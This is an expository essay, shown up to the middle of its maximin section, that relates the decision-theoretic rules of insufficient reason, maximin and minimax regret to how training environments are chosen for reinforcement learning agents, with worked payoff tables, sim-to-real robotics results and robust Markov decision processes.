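# Choosing training distributions under ignorance: insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret

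## Choosing what to train on when the deployment conditions are unknown

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. One environment is rarely enough, because a robot that has practised on only one arrangement of objects may fail on another. The designer therefore chooses a *training distribution*, the probabilities with which different environments appear during training. Ideally these would match the conditions the agent will meet in use, but very often nobody knows those conditions. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a bin in a warehouse. The designer can describe how the objects might lie, some stacked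 on others, without knowing how often each arrangement occurs in the real warehouse.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on unknown facts, has three classical rules for this kind of problem. The rule of *insufficient reason* is to treat every possibility as equally likely and choose the option with the best average outcome. *Maximin* is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. *Minimax regret* is to choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, where a shortfall is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same conditions. Each rule corresponds to a way of training agents, so old disputes about the rules bear on what to train on.

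### The decision table

A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each *state of the world*, a description of the facts that affect the outcome and that the chooser does not control. Each cell holds a payoff, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes how the statistician Leonard Savage put the problems of his field into these everyday terms in 1951. Savage's first example was whether to carry an umbrella. With invented payoffs:

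| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 |

If a forecast puts the chance of rain at 70 percent, the chooser can compare the average payoffs. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6 on average, and leaving it is worth 3. (The break-even point is a 50 percent chance of rain.) Decision theorists call this a choice under *risk*. Without a forecast or any other basis for a probability, it becomes a *decision under ignorance*. The chooser can still list the states and the payoffs in each, but has no probabilities with which to average them.

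The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight. According to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Knight held that numerical probabilities do not apply when the chooser does not know the relevant statistical frequencies. Ellsberg adds that many people had always doubted whether the distinction affects how anyone behaves. Savage shared this doubt, at least for individuals. He argued that a single person always has some degree of belief in each state, and that those degrees of belief can serve as probabilities. He made an exception for groups, which have no probabilities of their own when their members hold different beliefs and nothing favours one member's beliefs over another's. A team of engineers who disagree about where customers will take their robot closely resembles such a group.

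Complete ignorance is an extreme case. Luce and Raiffa (1957) treat it separately from "partial ignorance", and most designers are probably only partially ignorant. They know that some conditions are common and others rare, but can't defend a probability for either. The three rules address complete ignorance, and a designer who knows more should want to use that knowledge.

Some options can be compared without probabilities. An option *dominates* another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. The chooser loses nothing in any state by switching to the dominating option, provided that the switch does not itself change which state holds. Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls a statistical procedure *admissible* if no other procedure dominates it. Dominance is about as safe as principles of choice get, but it settles few choices.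 In the umbrella table, for example, each option does better in one column, so neither dominates.

### Policies as rows, levels as columns

In the training version of the table, each column is a *level*, one fully specified environment such as a maze layout. Each row is a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The payoff in each cell is the *return*, the total reward the policy collects on that level, usually with later rewards discounted.

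A whole policy can be treated as one option, even though an agent makes thousands of small choices on a single level. Savage had already gone much further and was willing to think of a person's entire life as one act, the choice of a set of maxims that covers every eventuality. He admitted that this was far-fetched for people, but it describes a trained agent almost literally, because the policy fixes in advance how the agent will respond to anything it might observe.

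In an example that later sections reuse, an agent has to reach a goal on one of three floor plans. Open has nothing in the way, Maze has a route that winds between walls, and Sealed has walls that close the goal off completely. The designer considers three policies. Sprint heads straight for the goal, Search explores methodically, and Stay does not move.

| | Open | Maze | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
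| Sprint | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| Search | 60 | 80 | −30 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative numbers stand for effort spent on a goal that the agent cannot reach, and Search spends more of it. No policy dominates another, because each is best on one level: Sprint on Open, Search on Maze and Stay on Sealed. A fourth policy with returns of 50, 10 and −40 would do worse than Search on every level, so the designer could discard it. If she had probabilities for the three levels, she could take weighted averages, as with the umbrella. Without them she needs another rule, and insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret lead to three different policies.

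Unlike the person with the umbrella, the designer cannot simply pick a row, because nobody writes Search by hand. She controls the training distribution, and learning determines the policy. A rule for choosing among policies is therefore useful to her only if she can turn it into a rule for choosing levels.

### Environments with free parameters

That conversion needs a precise account of what the designer supplies. The usual model of one fully specified environment is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of

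- a set A of actions, a set O of observations and a set S of states;
- a transition function P: S × A → Δ(S), where Δ(S) means the set of probability distributions over S. It gives the chances of each next state after an action;
- a function I: S → O that fixes what the agent observes in each state;
- a reward function R: S → ℝ and a discount factor γ.

If the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, r_T, where T is the final step, its return is U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T. The word "state" has two meanings here. A state in S is a momentary situation inside a level, such as the agent's position in the maze, while a "state of the world" in the decision table is the whole level. Chance can also affect what happens inside a level, for instance if the agent sometimes slips on the floor, but the model specifies those probabilities, so they are a matter of risk. The ignorance is about which level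 the agent will face.

Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters to the POMDP and call the result an *underspecified* POMDP. The transition function becomes P: S × A × Θ → Δ(S), so what happens after an action also depends on a parameter value θ, which may change from step to step. A complete specification is therefore a sequence of values, one for each step, and Θᵀ is the set of all such sequences. Fixing one sequence turns the underspecified environment into an ordinary POMDP, called a level. The set of all these levels is the *level space*.

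Dennis and colleagues used two spaces of levels. In one, a simulated one-legged hopper has to keep moving while extra torques act on its joints, and the parameters are the torques at each time step. The other consists of mazes on a 15 × 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles free. The parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, and the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch at a time. Mazes with exactly 50 blocks already have more than 10⁴⁷ possible layouts, so nobody could write out the decision table for this toy problem, let alone for a warehouse, but the table is still useful for defining what training is supposed to achieve.

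The choice of parameters already partly determines the training distribution. Maskin (1979), in a formal treatment of choice under ignorance, defines a decision as a map from an exhaustive list of states to consequences, and points out that the same world can be described by many such lists. The designer of a level space likewise chooses both what can vary and how to encode it, and the encoding can matter a great deal in practice. Dennis and colleagues trained a maze generator under two encodings. In the one they kept, the generator chooses a tile for each object in turn. In the other, it goes through the 169 tiles in order and places the agent, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The mazes that agents learned to solve had shortest paths averaging about 15 steps with the first encoding and about 2 with the second. They guess that an untrained generator using the second encoding produces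 mostly impossible mazes, from which agents learn nothing. The second encoding also allows more than 50 blocks, so the comparison is not quite clean, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

### From a policy to a distribution over levels

*Unsupervised environment design* is the automatic generation of a training distribution from an underspecified environment. Training starts from a random policy. The system generates levels to suit that policy, trains the agent on them for a while, generates new levels to suit the updated policy, and carries on until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. Dennis and colleagues capture the step that generates levels in a single function, the *environment policy*:

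Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ)

Π is the set of possible policies. The environment policy Λ takes the agent's current policy π and returns Λ(π), a probability distribution over the levels on which the agent trains next. Despite its name, Λ is a rule for choosing levels, not a policy that an agent follows. It may ignore π and return the same distribution every time.

An environment policy Λ also ranks policies, scoring each policy π by its average return on the levels in Λ(π). Dennis and colleagues show that this can produce nearly any ranking. They say that one policy *totally dominates* another when its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. For deterministic policies in a finite environment, they prove that some environment policy produces a given ranking if and only if the ranking meets two conditions. It must place a totally dominating policy above the one it dominates, and it must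 rank two policies as equal if both get the same fixed return on every level.

The proof relies on Λ being able to give each policy a different set of levels. Shifting weight between levels can move a policy's score anywhere between its lowest and highest returns. In the example above, Sprint can score anything from −5 to 100 and Search anything from −30 to 80, while Stay always scores 0. To rank Search first, Stay second and Sprint last, the designer can score Search on Maze, which gives 80, and Sprint on Sealed, which gives −5. She can produce any of the six strict orderings of the three policies.

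Dennis and colleagues conclude that, on reasonable assumptions, environment design and decision under ignorance are the same problem. This seems right as a claim about what the framework can express, but it is weaker as a claim about training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable Λ exists for almost any ranking, including unreasonable ones, so it gives no reason to prefer one decision rule to another. It also does not guarantee that an agent trained on the levels in Λ(π), which change as π changes, will reach the policy that Λ ranks highest.

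### Where the rules come from

Insufficient reason is also called the Laplace criterion, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Wald proposed maximin in 1939 as a way to choose statistical procedures without prior probabilities. He counted outcomes as losses, so his version minimises the maximum loss and is called "minimax". By 1945 he was describing the statistician's problem as a game against Nature. He granted that Nature hardly wishes to harm the statistician, but thought it not unreasonable to behave as if it did. In his 1950 book he defended the rule as a reasonable solution when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

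Minimax regret began as a reading of Wald. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book, Savage defined the loss from an act in a given state, as Giocoli recounts, as the most that any act could have earned in that state minus what this act earns. He presented minimising the largest such loss as Wald's own principle, and complained that Wald had failed to distinguish this loss from negative income. The two are equal when the best attainable income in every state is zero, which is true of Sealed in the example above but not of Open or Maze. Minimising the largest loss is maximin if loss means negative income and minimax regret if it is defined as Savage defined it, although the word "regret" came later and Savage adopted it only half-heartedly in his 1954 book. Meanwhile, in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum published in 1954, the mathematician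 John Milnor compared the competing criteria by the axioms they satisfy.

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues matched the rules to training methods, using Milnor's labels for the rules. Two of the methods were already in use. *Domain randomization* draws levels from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one. Adversarial training on returns adds an *adversary*, a part of the training system that picks levels to lower the agent's return. Their own method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses an adversary that picks levels to raise the agent's *regret*, which is the best return any policy could get on the level minus the return the agent gets there.

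| Decision rule | Training method | Environment policy Λ(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Domain randomization | The uniform distribution over all levels, whatever π is |
| Maximin (Wald) | Adversary that lowers the agent's return | The level on which π gets its lowest return |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Adversary that raises the agent's regret (PAIRED) | A mixture of the level on which π has its highest regret and a baseline distribution, weighted so that the score of π falls as its largest regret grows |

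The right-hand column describes ideals that training only approximates. Instead of searching 10⁴⁷ mazes for the one with the lowest return, a neural network learns to propose mazes and gets as close as it can. The gap between ideal and practice is widest in the bottom row, because regret depends on the best possible return on a level, which the designer usually does not know. PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent on the same levels. The vocabulary has still lasted. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis at University College London, includes the underspecified POMDP in its background chapter, alongside standard material on reinforcement learning.

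## Insufficient reason: train on all levels equally often

Under insufficient reason, an option's score is its average payoff, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, where u₁, …, uₙ are its payoffs in the n possible states. Across the three floor plans, Sprint scores (100 + 20 − 5)/3 ≈ 38.3, Search scores (60 + 80 − 30)/3 ≈ 36.7 and Stay scores 0, so the rule selects Sprint by a thin margin. Search would score higher if the designer raised the probability of Maze from a third to just over 35 percent and split the rest evenly between Open and Sealed.

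### The Bayesian case

The score is an expected payoff, calculated as in the umbrella example but with 1/n in place of the forecast probabilities. The rule therefore has the advantages of expected-utility maximisation. For example, it never selects a dominated option, because the option that dominates it has a higher average.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have a further reason to like the rule. Following Savage, they hold that everyone has some probabilities, so the designer only has to work out which ones to use. Savage's theory does not specify these, and Sinn (1980) set out to fill that gap in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*. An old intuition holds that if she has no reason to think one level more likely than another, unequal probabilities would express a reason she does not have. Sinn formalizes this intuition by proving the rule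 from two axioms.

The axiom of *ordering* requires the chooser to rank all options consistently. The axiom of *independence* applies to two lotteries that are identical except for one prize. The chooser must rank the lotteries as she ranks the two prizes that differ, so swapping a prize for an equally good one never changes a lottery's worth. The proof runs as follows for Sprint.

1. Treat Sprint as a ticket that pays 100 on Open, 20 on Maze and −5 on Sealed. Make two more tickets by moving the payoffs along one place at a time, so that one pays −5, 100 and 20 on the three levels and the other pays 20, −5 and 100.
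2. A designer who has no idea which level is likelier must rank the three tickets as equally good. If she preferred one of them, she would be treating some level as more plausible than another.
3. Take a random device with three equally likely results, each of which awards the original ticket. Replace the prize for one result with the second ticket and the prize for another with the third. By independence, the device is still worth exactly as much as Sprint.
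4. On Open, the device now yields 100, −5 or 20 with probability 1/3 each. On Maze and on Sealed it yields the same three payoffs with the same probabilities, so it no longer matters which level holds.

Sprint is therefore worth as much as a lottery with known, equal chances of 100, 20 and −5. The same reasoning applies to any option and any number of states. To conclude that she should pick the option with the highest average, the designer also needs the remaining axioms of expected utility and payoffs that measure how much she values each outcome.

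The payoffs must also include everything she cares about, or step 2 fails. Sinn gives the example of a driver who would rather receive $800 after an accident than without one. This preference seems to reflect a belief about accidents, but it disappears once the payoffs include the accident's $1,000 cost.

Step 3 is more controversial because of a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In Sinn's version, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown ratio. A player names a colour and wins $100 if the next ball matches it. People usually offer more to play with the first urn. Sinn, following Howard Raiffa, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose a coin picks the colour for the unknown urn. If a share b of the balls is black, the chance of winning is 0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5, the same as with the first urn. People typically say they would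 pay no more for the coin version than for naming a colour themselves, which commits them to valuing the two urns equally.

A player can escape this conclusion by insisting that the coin is worth paying for because it turns an unknown chance into a known one. This position is consistent, but it violates independence, since the coin only mixes two bets that the player ranks as equal. Sinn's proof should therefore persuade those who see no value in randomising as protection against ignorance, but it probably won't persuade others.

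### Maskin's characterisation

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, reaches the same rule without a random device. He lists conditions on a rule for choosing and shows that only insufficient reason meets them all:

- *Ordering*: the choices follow a single ranking of the options, which does not change when the chooser adds or removes other options.
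- *Admissibility*: the rule never selects a dominated option.
- *Continuity*: if an option stays among the best as payoffs approach some limit, it is still among the best at the limit.
- *Symmetry*: the names of the states make no difference.
- *Linearity*: multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the choice.
- *Independence of non-discriminating states*: adding a state in which every option pays the same does not change the choice.

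The last condition was new to this debate. Together with continuity and a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu, it implies that the ranking comes from adding up a separate score for each state, g₁(u₁) + … + gₙ(uₙ). Symmetry then makes all the functions gᵢ the same function g, and admissibility makes g increasing. Many rules still fit at this point, including rules that count a loss for more than a gain of equal size. Linearity removes them by forcing g to be a straight line, which leaves the plain sum of the payoffs, and the sum ranks options exactly as the average does. (Maskin's statement of the theorem leaves out linearity, but his proof and his summary table both use it.)

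Each condition is hard to fault on its own, but together they presuppose a payoff scale on which differences are meaningful. Maskin obtains this scale by assuming that the chooser follows the expected-utility axioms for lotteries with known odds. He admits that this is a bit odd in a theory that rejects probabilities, but the theorem doesn't hold without it. In reinforcement learning, the returns serve as the payoffs, and the designer must ensure that a return of 100 is twice as good as a return of 50.

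### Domain randomization

A designer can apply the rule through domain randomization, without filling in a decision table. At the start of each episode, domain randomization draws a level at random. The agent plays it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher returns. If every level is equally likely, the policy's average return over many episodes approaches its score under insufficient reason, so the algorithm is optimizing the policy for that score. Sampling works even when there are far too many levels to list.

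In practice, designers seldom treat all levels as equally likely. At OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a controller for a robot hand that turns a block to a requested orientation (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). They scaled surface friction by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.7 and 1.3, and the masses of the block and the robot's parts by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. They scaled joint damping by a factor drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 0.3 and 3, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. They added bell-shaped noise to gravity, so small deviations were more common than large ones. They centred many of the parameters on values measured from the real hand.

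More recent descriptions of domain randomization rely on more prior knowledge. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) describes it as sampling near the nominal values of uncertain parameters. *ZEST* (2026), a method for training athletic robots, varies the masses of the robot's parts only slightly around their nominal values, because too much variation made policies overly conservative or aggressive. Engineers are in effect maximising expected return under their own prior, and insufficient reason determines at most the shape of the distribution within the ranges they choose.

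### From simulation to real robots

The OpenAI hand remains the classic success. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many rotations in a row the real hand completed before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50. Over ten trials, the median was 13 for a policy trained with all the randomizations, 2 for one trained with all but the variation in physical parameters, and 0 for one trained with none. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization, compared with about 3 years without it. The fully randomized policy still did worse on the real hand than in simulation, where it reached the maximum of 50.

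Memory seems to have helped a good deal. The policy was a recurrent network, which can carry information from one moment to the next. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its internal state correctly indicated in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory had medians of only 3 to 3.5 on the real hand. So a policy trained on many levels need not end up with a single compromise behaviour if the agent can work out which level it is on. In the running example, an agent with memory could set off like Sprint and switch to searching when it meets a wall.

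The approach still works for much newer systems, many of which learn from simulated demonstrations instead of rewards. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. Models trained on unvaried simulated data did poorly on the real robot. Camera position and table height were the most useful factors to vary, but varying everything together, including background, lighting and clutter, worked best.

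More variation is not always better, however. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10 cm window. For the robot-control model Pi 0.5, success depended on how widely the objects' positions varied in training:

| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
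| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so neighbouring rows differ by only one or two successes, and the wider ranges also used more demonstrations. Some variation clearly seems better than none, but the table cannot establish that 20 cm is the best width. Theory does not yet help much with this choice. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, all known bounds on the drop in performance from simulation to reality assume at least a finite set of actions, while most robots can vary their movements continuously.

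### How the division into states changes the answer

Sinn and Maskin both take the list of states as given. Suppose Maze comes in two versions, one with red walls and one with blue walls, and every policy gets the same return on both. If the designer counts them as two levels, Sprint averages (100 + 20 + 20 − 5)/4 = 33.75 and Search averages (60 + 80 + 80 − 30)/4 = 47.5. The rule now selects Search, although only the way she counts levels has changed.

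This is the main objection to insufficient reason. Maskin discusses a condition that would rule out such reversals, namely that splitting a state into several copies with identical payoffs should not affect the choice. He thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other, and insufficient reason violates it. Sinn's proof does not answer the objection, because it shows what follows from equal ignorance about a particular list of levels. A designer equally ignorant about three levels gives Maze a probability of 1/3, and one equally ignorant about four gives it 1/2, so nobody can be equally ignorant about both lists at once.

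When the possibilities form a continuum, there is not even a number of states to divide by. In the late 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. He gave three answers, each of which seems to treat all chords alike:

- Pick the two endpoints uniformly on the circle. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the opposite third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
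- Pick a radius, then a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle. The midpoint has to fall within a circle of half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that a finite list does not avoid the paradox, because its items may not be the right ones to treat as equally likely. The two versions of Maze are an example.

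OpenAI's engineers faced the continuous version of this problem when they set the joint damping. Their log-uniform distribution put the scaling factor below 1 in about 52 percent of episodes, while a uniform distribution over the same range would have done so in 26 percent. Either distribution could be said to treat all values of damping equally.

The effect is strongest in the grid mazes of Dennis and colleagues, whose version of domain randomization places each block independently and uniformly. Suppose that 50 blocks land at random on different tiles of the 13 × 13 interior. A particular straight wall across the room, with one gap, needs 12 particular tiles to be full, which happens about once in six million layouts. Even if the wall may run along any row or column away from the edge, with its gap anywhere, only about one layout in 29,000 contains one, and a proper maze needs several walls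 that fit together. Weighting every layout equally therefore produces almost no mazes, which helps to explain why agents trained this way did badly in hand-designed mazes. A designer who divided the space into open rooms, mazes and sealed rooms, and weighted those three groups equally, would train agents on mazes a third of the time.

### Attempts to settle the weights

Some replies appeal to symmetry. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that indifference should extend to everything a problem leaves unspecified. Since Bertrand does not give the circle's size or position, Jaynes reasoned that the answer should not depend on them, and concluded that it is 1/2. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that his method still depends on how one selects the chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) derives only a weaker requirement from indifference, that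 rotating the circle should make no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with it. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues instead that the problem has a unique solution once the question is unambiguous and one applies the rule at the point where the randomization really occurs.

That last piece of advice is good when a known mechanism produces the chords, but the designer doesn't know what mechanism will produce her customers' floor plans. She can reasonably use symmetry to weight a maze and its mirror image equally. But symmetry doesn't determine how much weight mazes should get compared with scattered blocks, and her choice of policy depends on that.

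Sinn suggests treating ignorance about the division like any other ignorance. In his example, which comes from Savage, someone draws two balls from an urn that contains two white balls, two black balls or one of each. Counting three states gives a mixed pair a probability of 1/3, and counting the two orders of a mixed pair separately gives 1/2. With no reason to prefer either count, Sinn weights them equally and gets 5/12. The same calculation gives Maze a probability of about 42 percent, which is enough for Search to win. But a designer who thought of another way to divide the levels would get a different number.

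Sinn also allows the chooser to arrange the states in a tree and split the probability equally at each fork. If the first fork separates Open, Maze and Sealed, and the wall colours branch off below Maze, each coloured maze gets 1/6 and Sprint wins again. This handles trivial duplicates, as long as someone has decided which distinctions belong at the first fork. Sinn concedes that finding objective probabilities requires correctly distinguished states, and he regards the general problem as unsolved. This doesn't trouble him much because his own probabilities are subjective, but it should trouble a designer more, because her robot has to work in the actual warehouse.

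*An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) explains that John Maynard Keynes renamed Laplace's rule the "principle of indifference" and criticised it. The paper finds that the dispute has little appeal today, because people now treat priors as reference tools for handling data and not as truths. This works because data gradually correct a poor prior. A training distribution is not corrected in this way unless the designer collects data about the conditions of use, and once she can do that, it is not obvious that she should train on a wide range at all.

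Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and rod length stood in for the real robot. Scores are negative, and higher is better. Training at the engineer's mistaken initial guess gave a return of −771. Training uniformly over a wide range that included the true values barely improved on this, at −749. Ten short measurement runs on the target, followed by training at the estimated values alone, gave −344, and fifty runs gave −337. Once any measurements were available, widening the range never improved the average return. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. (A policy with memory might do better, but they do not report testing one.)

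The setting strongly favours measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the training simulator could reproduce the target exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide randomization to be more useful for real robots, which have friction, delays and contacts that simulators model inaccurately. Even on the pendulum, it helped when the initial guess was very far off and no measurements were available. Their result supports the modest rule of measuring what one can and randomizing over what remains unknown, which most Bayesians would accept anyway. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a similar benefit from real data in a harder setting, where adding real demonstrations to simulated ones raised average success on six tasks from 45 to 83 percent.

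Another reply is to set the ranges according to the agent's progress. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues call this *automatic domain randomization* in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each parameter's lower and upper bounds both start at its calibrated value. The system regularly fixes one parameter at one of its bounds, draws the others uniformly from their current ranges, and measures the agent's performance. If the average performance passes a high threshold, the bound moves outwards, and if it falls below a low threshold, the bound moves back.

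On the block task, the 2018 policy, with its hand-tuned ranges, now achieved a median of only 2 rotations over ten trials, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed since. A new policy trained for about 14 days on the old ranges achieved a median of 1, and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges achieved 11.5. These two policies differed only in their training distributions. The longest and largest run reached 42, but it used more computation. Policies also trained more slowly on fixed wide ranges than on ranges that grew, so the order in which an agent sees its levels matters as well as their final mix.

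Automatic domain randomization removes the need to guess how wide the parameter ranges should be. The designer still has to choose the parameters, as *Physical AI* notes, and also the scale on which each one varies. Because the method draws the parameters independently, it would not build mazes either. Widening the range of positions for every block only scatters the blocks further. The method also no longer follows insufficient reason in the strict sense, since the training distribution now depends on the policy.

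### Averages and guaranteed success

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, averaging can favor a policy that fails on some levels over one that always succeeds. Dennis and colleagues construct a decision table with six policies. One earns 75 on every level and always succeeds. The other five each average 80 under equal weights, but none succeeds on every level. Insufficient reason selects one of those five. Changing the weights does not help, because under any distribution at least one of the five still averages 80 or more.

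A Bayesian will answer that the payoffs are wrong. If failure is much worse than its payoff reflects, the designer should lower that payoff, and the average will then favour the reliable policy. This is fair, but she then has to decide how many successes on other levels would make up for one failure, and she may be unwilling to name a number for a robot that works around people.

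## Maximin: train on the levels where the agent does worst

Maximin scores an option by its lowest payoff, min(u₁, …, uₙ), instead of its average, so the designer doesn't have to weigh failures on some levels against successes on others. In the table by Dennis and colleagues, five of the six policies have a worst return of 0, so maximin selects the sixth, which earns 75 on every level.

Its choice in the floor-plan example is less appealing:

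| | Open | Maze | Sealed | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| Search | 60 | 80 | −30 | −30 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects Stay. An adversary that lowers the agent's return plays Sealed against Sprint and Search. Against Stay, the return is the same on every level, so the adversary can play Sealed then too. Stay and Sealed then form an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. The agent trains only in sealed rooms and learns not to move.

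### A guarantee without probabilities

The argument for maximin is that it gives the designer the best available guarantee across levels. If the maximin policy has a worst-case score of 60, it returns at least 60 on every level in the level space, and no other policy guarantees more. (The return on a level is an average over chance events such as slips, so a single run can still go worse.) The designer also doesn't have to assign probabilities to the levels, which she could get wrong. A good average over randomized levels would tell her little about how her robot will do in the particular warehouse where it ends up.

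Maximin also escapes the main objection to insufficient reason, because counting Maze twice, once with red walls and once with blue, doesn't change any policy's lowest return. It requires less information about the payoffs, too. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, observe that the choice stays the same under any transformation that preserves the payoffs' order. She therefore doesn't need to show that a return of 100 is twice as good as one of 50, but she does have to compare returns across levels, which is harder than it sounds.

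Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a maximin option is also the best option for a Bayesian with a *least favourable* prior, one that makes her best attainable average as low as possible. Here, a prior that puts all its weight on Sealed is least favourable. So are some others, but all of them give Sealed at least 80 percent, because below that Sprint has a positive average. A Bayesian who chose Stay would have to be fairly sure that the goal is out of reach, whereas someone who follows maximin chooses it whatever she believes, because nothing else guarantees 0.

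That attitude makes sense when a bad outcome is bad enough, or when someone will actually look for the worst case, as a burglar would with a security robot. Mosquera and colleagues call it cautious choice and say it aims to avoid disaster rather than find the best option. But a designer who fears disaster doesn't have to use maximin for everything. Wald remarks that some errors lead to deaths and others only to lost money, and that a statistician may then limit the probability of the graver errors and choose among the procedures that stay within that limit. A designer could likewise set a strict limit on collisions with people and use a different rule for everything else.

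### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers turned maximin into a method for sequential decisions in the mid-2000s, well before the boom in deep learning. A Markov decision process is a POMDP in which the agent observes the state directly. A *robust* one replaces the single transition function P with a set 𝒫 of candidates, the *uncertainty set*, and the objective becomes

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P)

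where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π if P is the true transition function. Each P is a column of the decision table, so the levels differ only in how the world responds to the agent's actions.

An agent with a good maximin policy can learn which column it is in. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the second to a state with no reward. In the other model, the actions are swapped. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 if the discount factor is 0.9. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which state follows, and take the rewarding action from then on, which guarantees about 4.3 out of a possible 4.7.

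Finding such policies is hard in general. Even checking whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some number can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large problems. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, the agent has no choices, and the adversary arranges the transitions so that the process revisits its one rewarding state as rarely as possible. Visits are rarest when the process follows a route that passes through every state once before coming back, and deciding whether a network contains such a route is a well-known NP-hard problem.

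The standard way out is to assume that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*. This means that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, so its choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. Let V(s) be the best return the agent can guarantee from state s. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ U(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′)V(s′) ]

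Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and U(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state s′. This equation takes the minimum over U(s, a), where the ordinary Bellman equation uses a single known distribution. Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor or go round it. Crossing leads to a state worth 100 with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Going round always leads to a state worth 60. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, crossing is worth 50 at worst, so the robot goes round.

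To solve the equation, the designer starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge on the solution. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a single pass can still take too much computation in practice because it contains so many minimisations. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with proposing the first efficient methods in 2005. The same paper gives faster methods for the harder case in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions available there. Without either kind of rectangularity, the repeated calculation is no longer guaranteed to converge,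 and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this as the reason such problems are so hard to handle.

Rectangularity can make the adversary stronger than the designer intends. If the same coating covers the warehouse floor, friction is high everywhere or low everywhere, but a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery on the corners and sticky on the straights. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and a single unknown number determines what happens in both. The value that hurts the agent most in one state helps it in the other, so the agent can guarantee an expected return of 1/4. If the adversary could set the number separately in each state, the guarantee would drop to 0.

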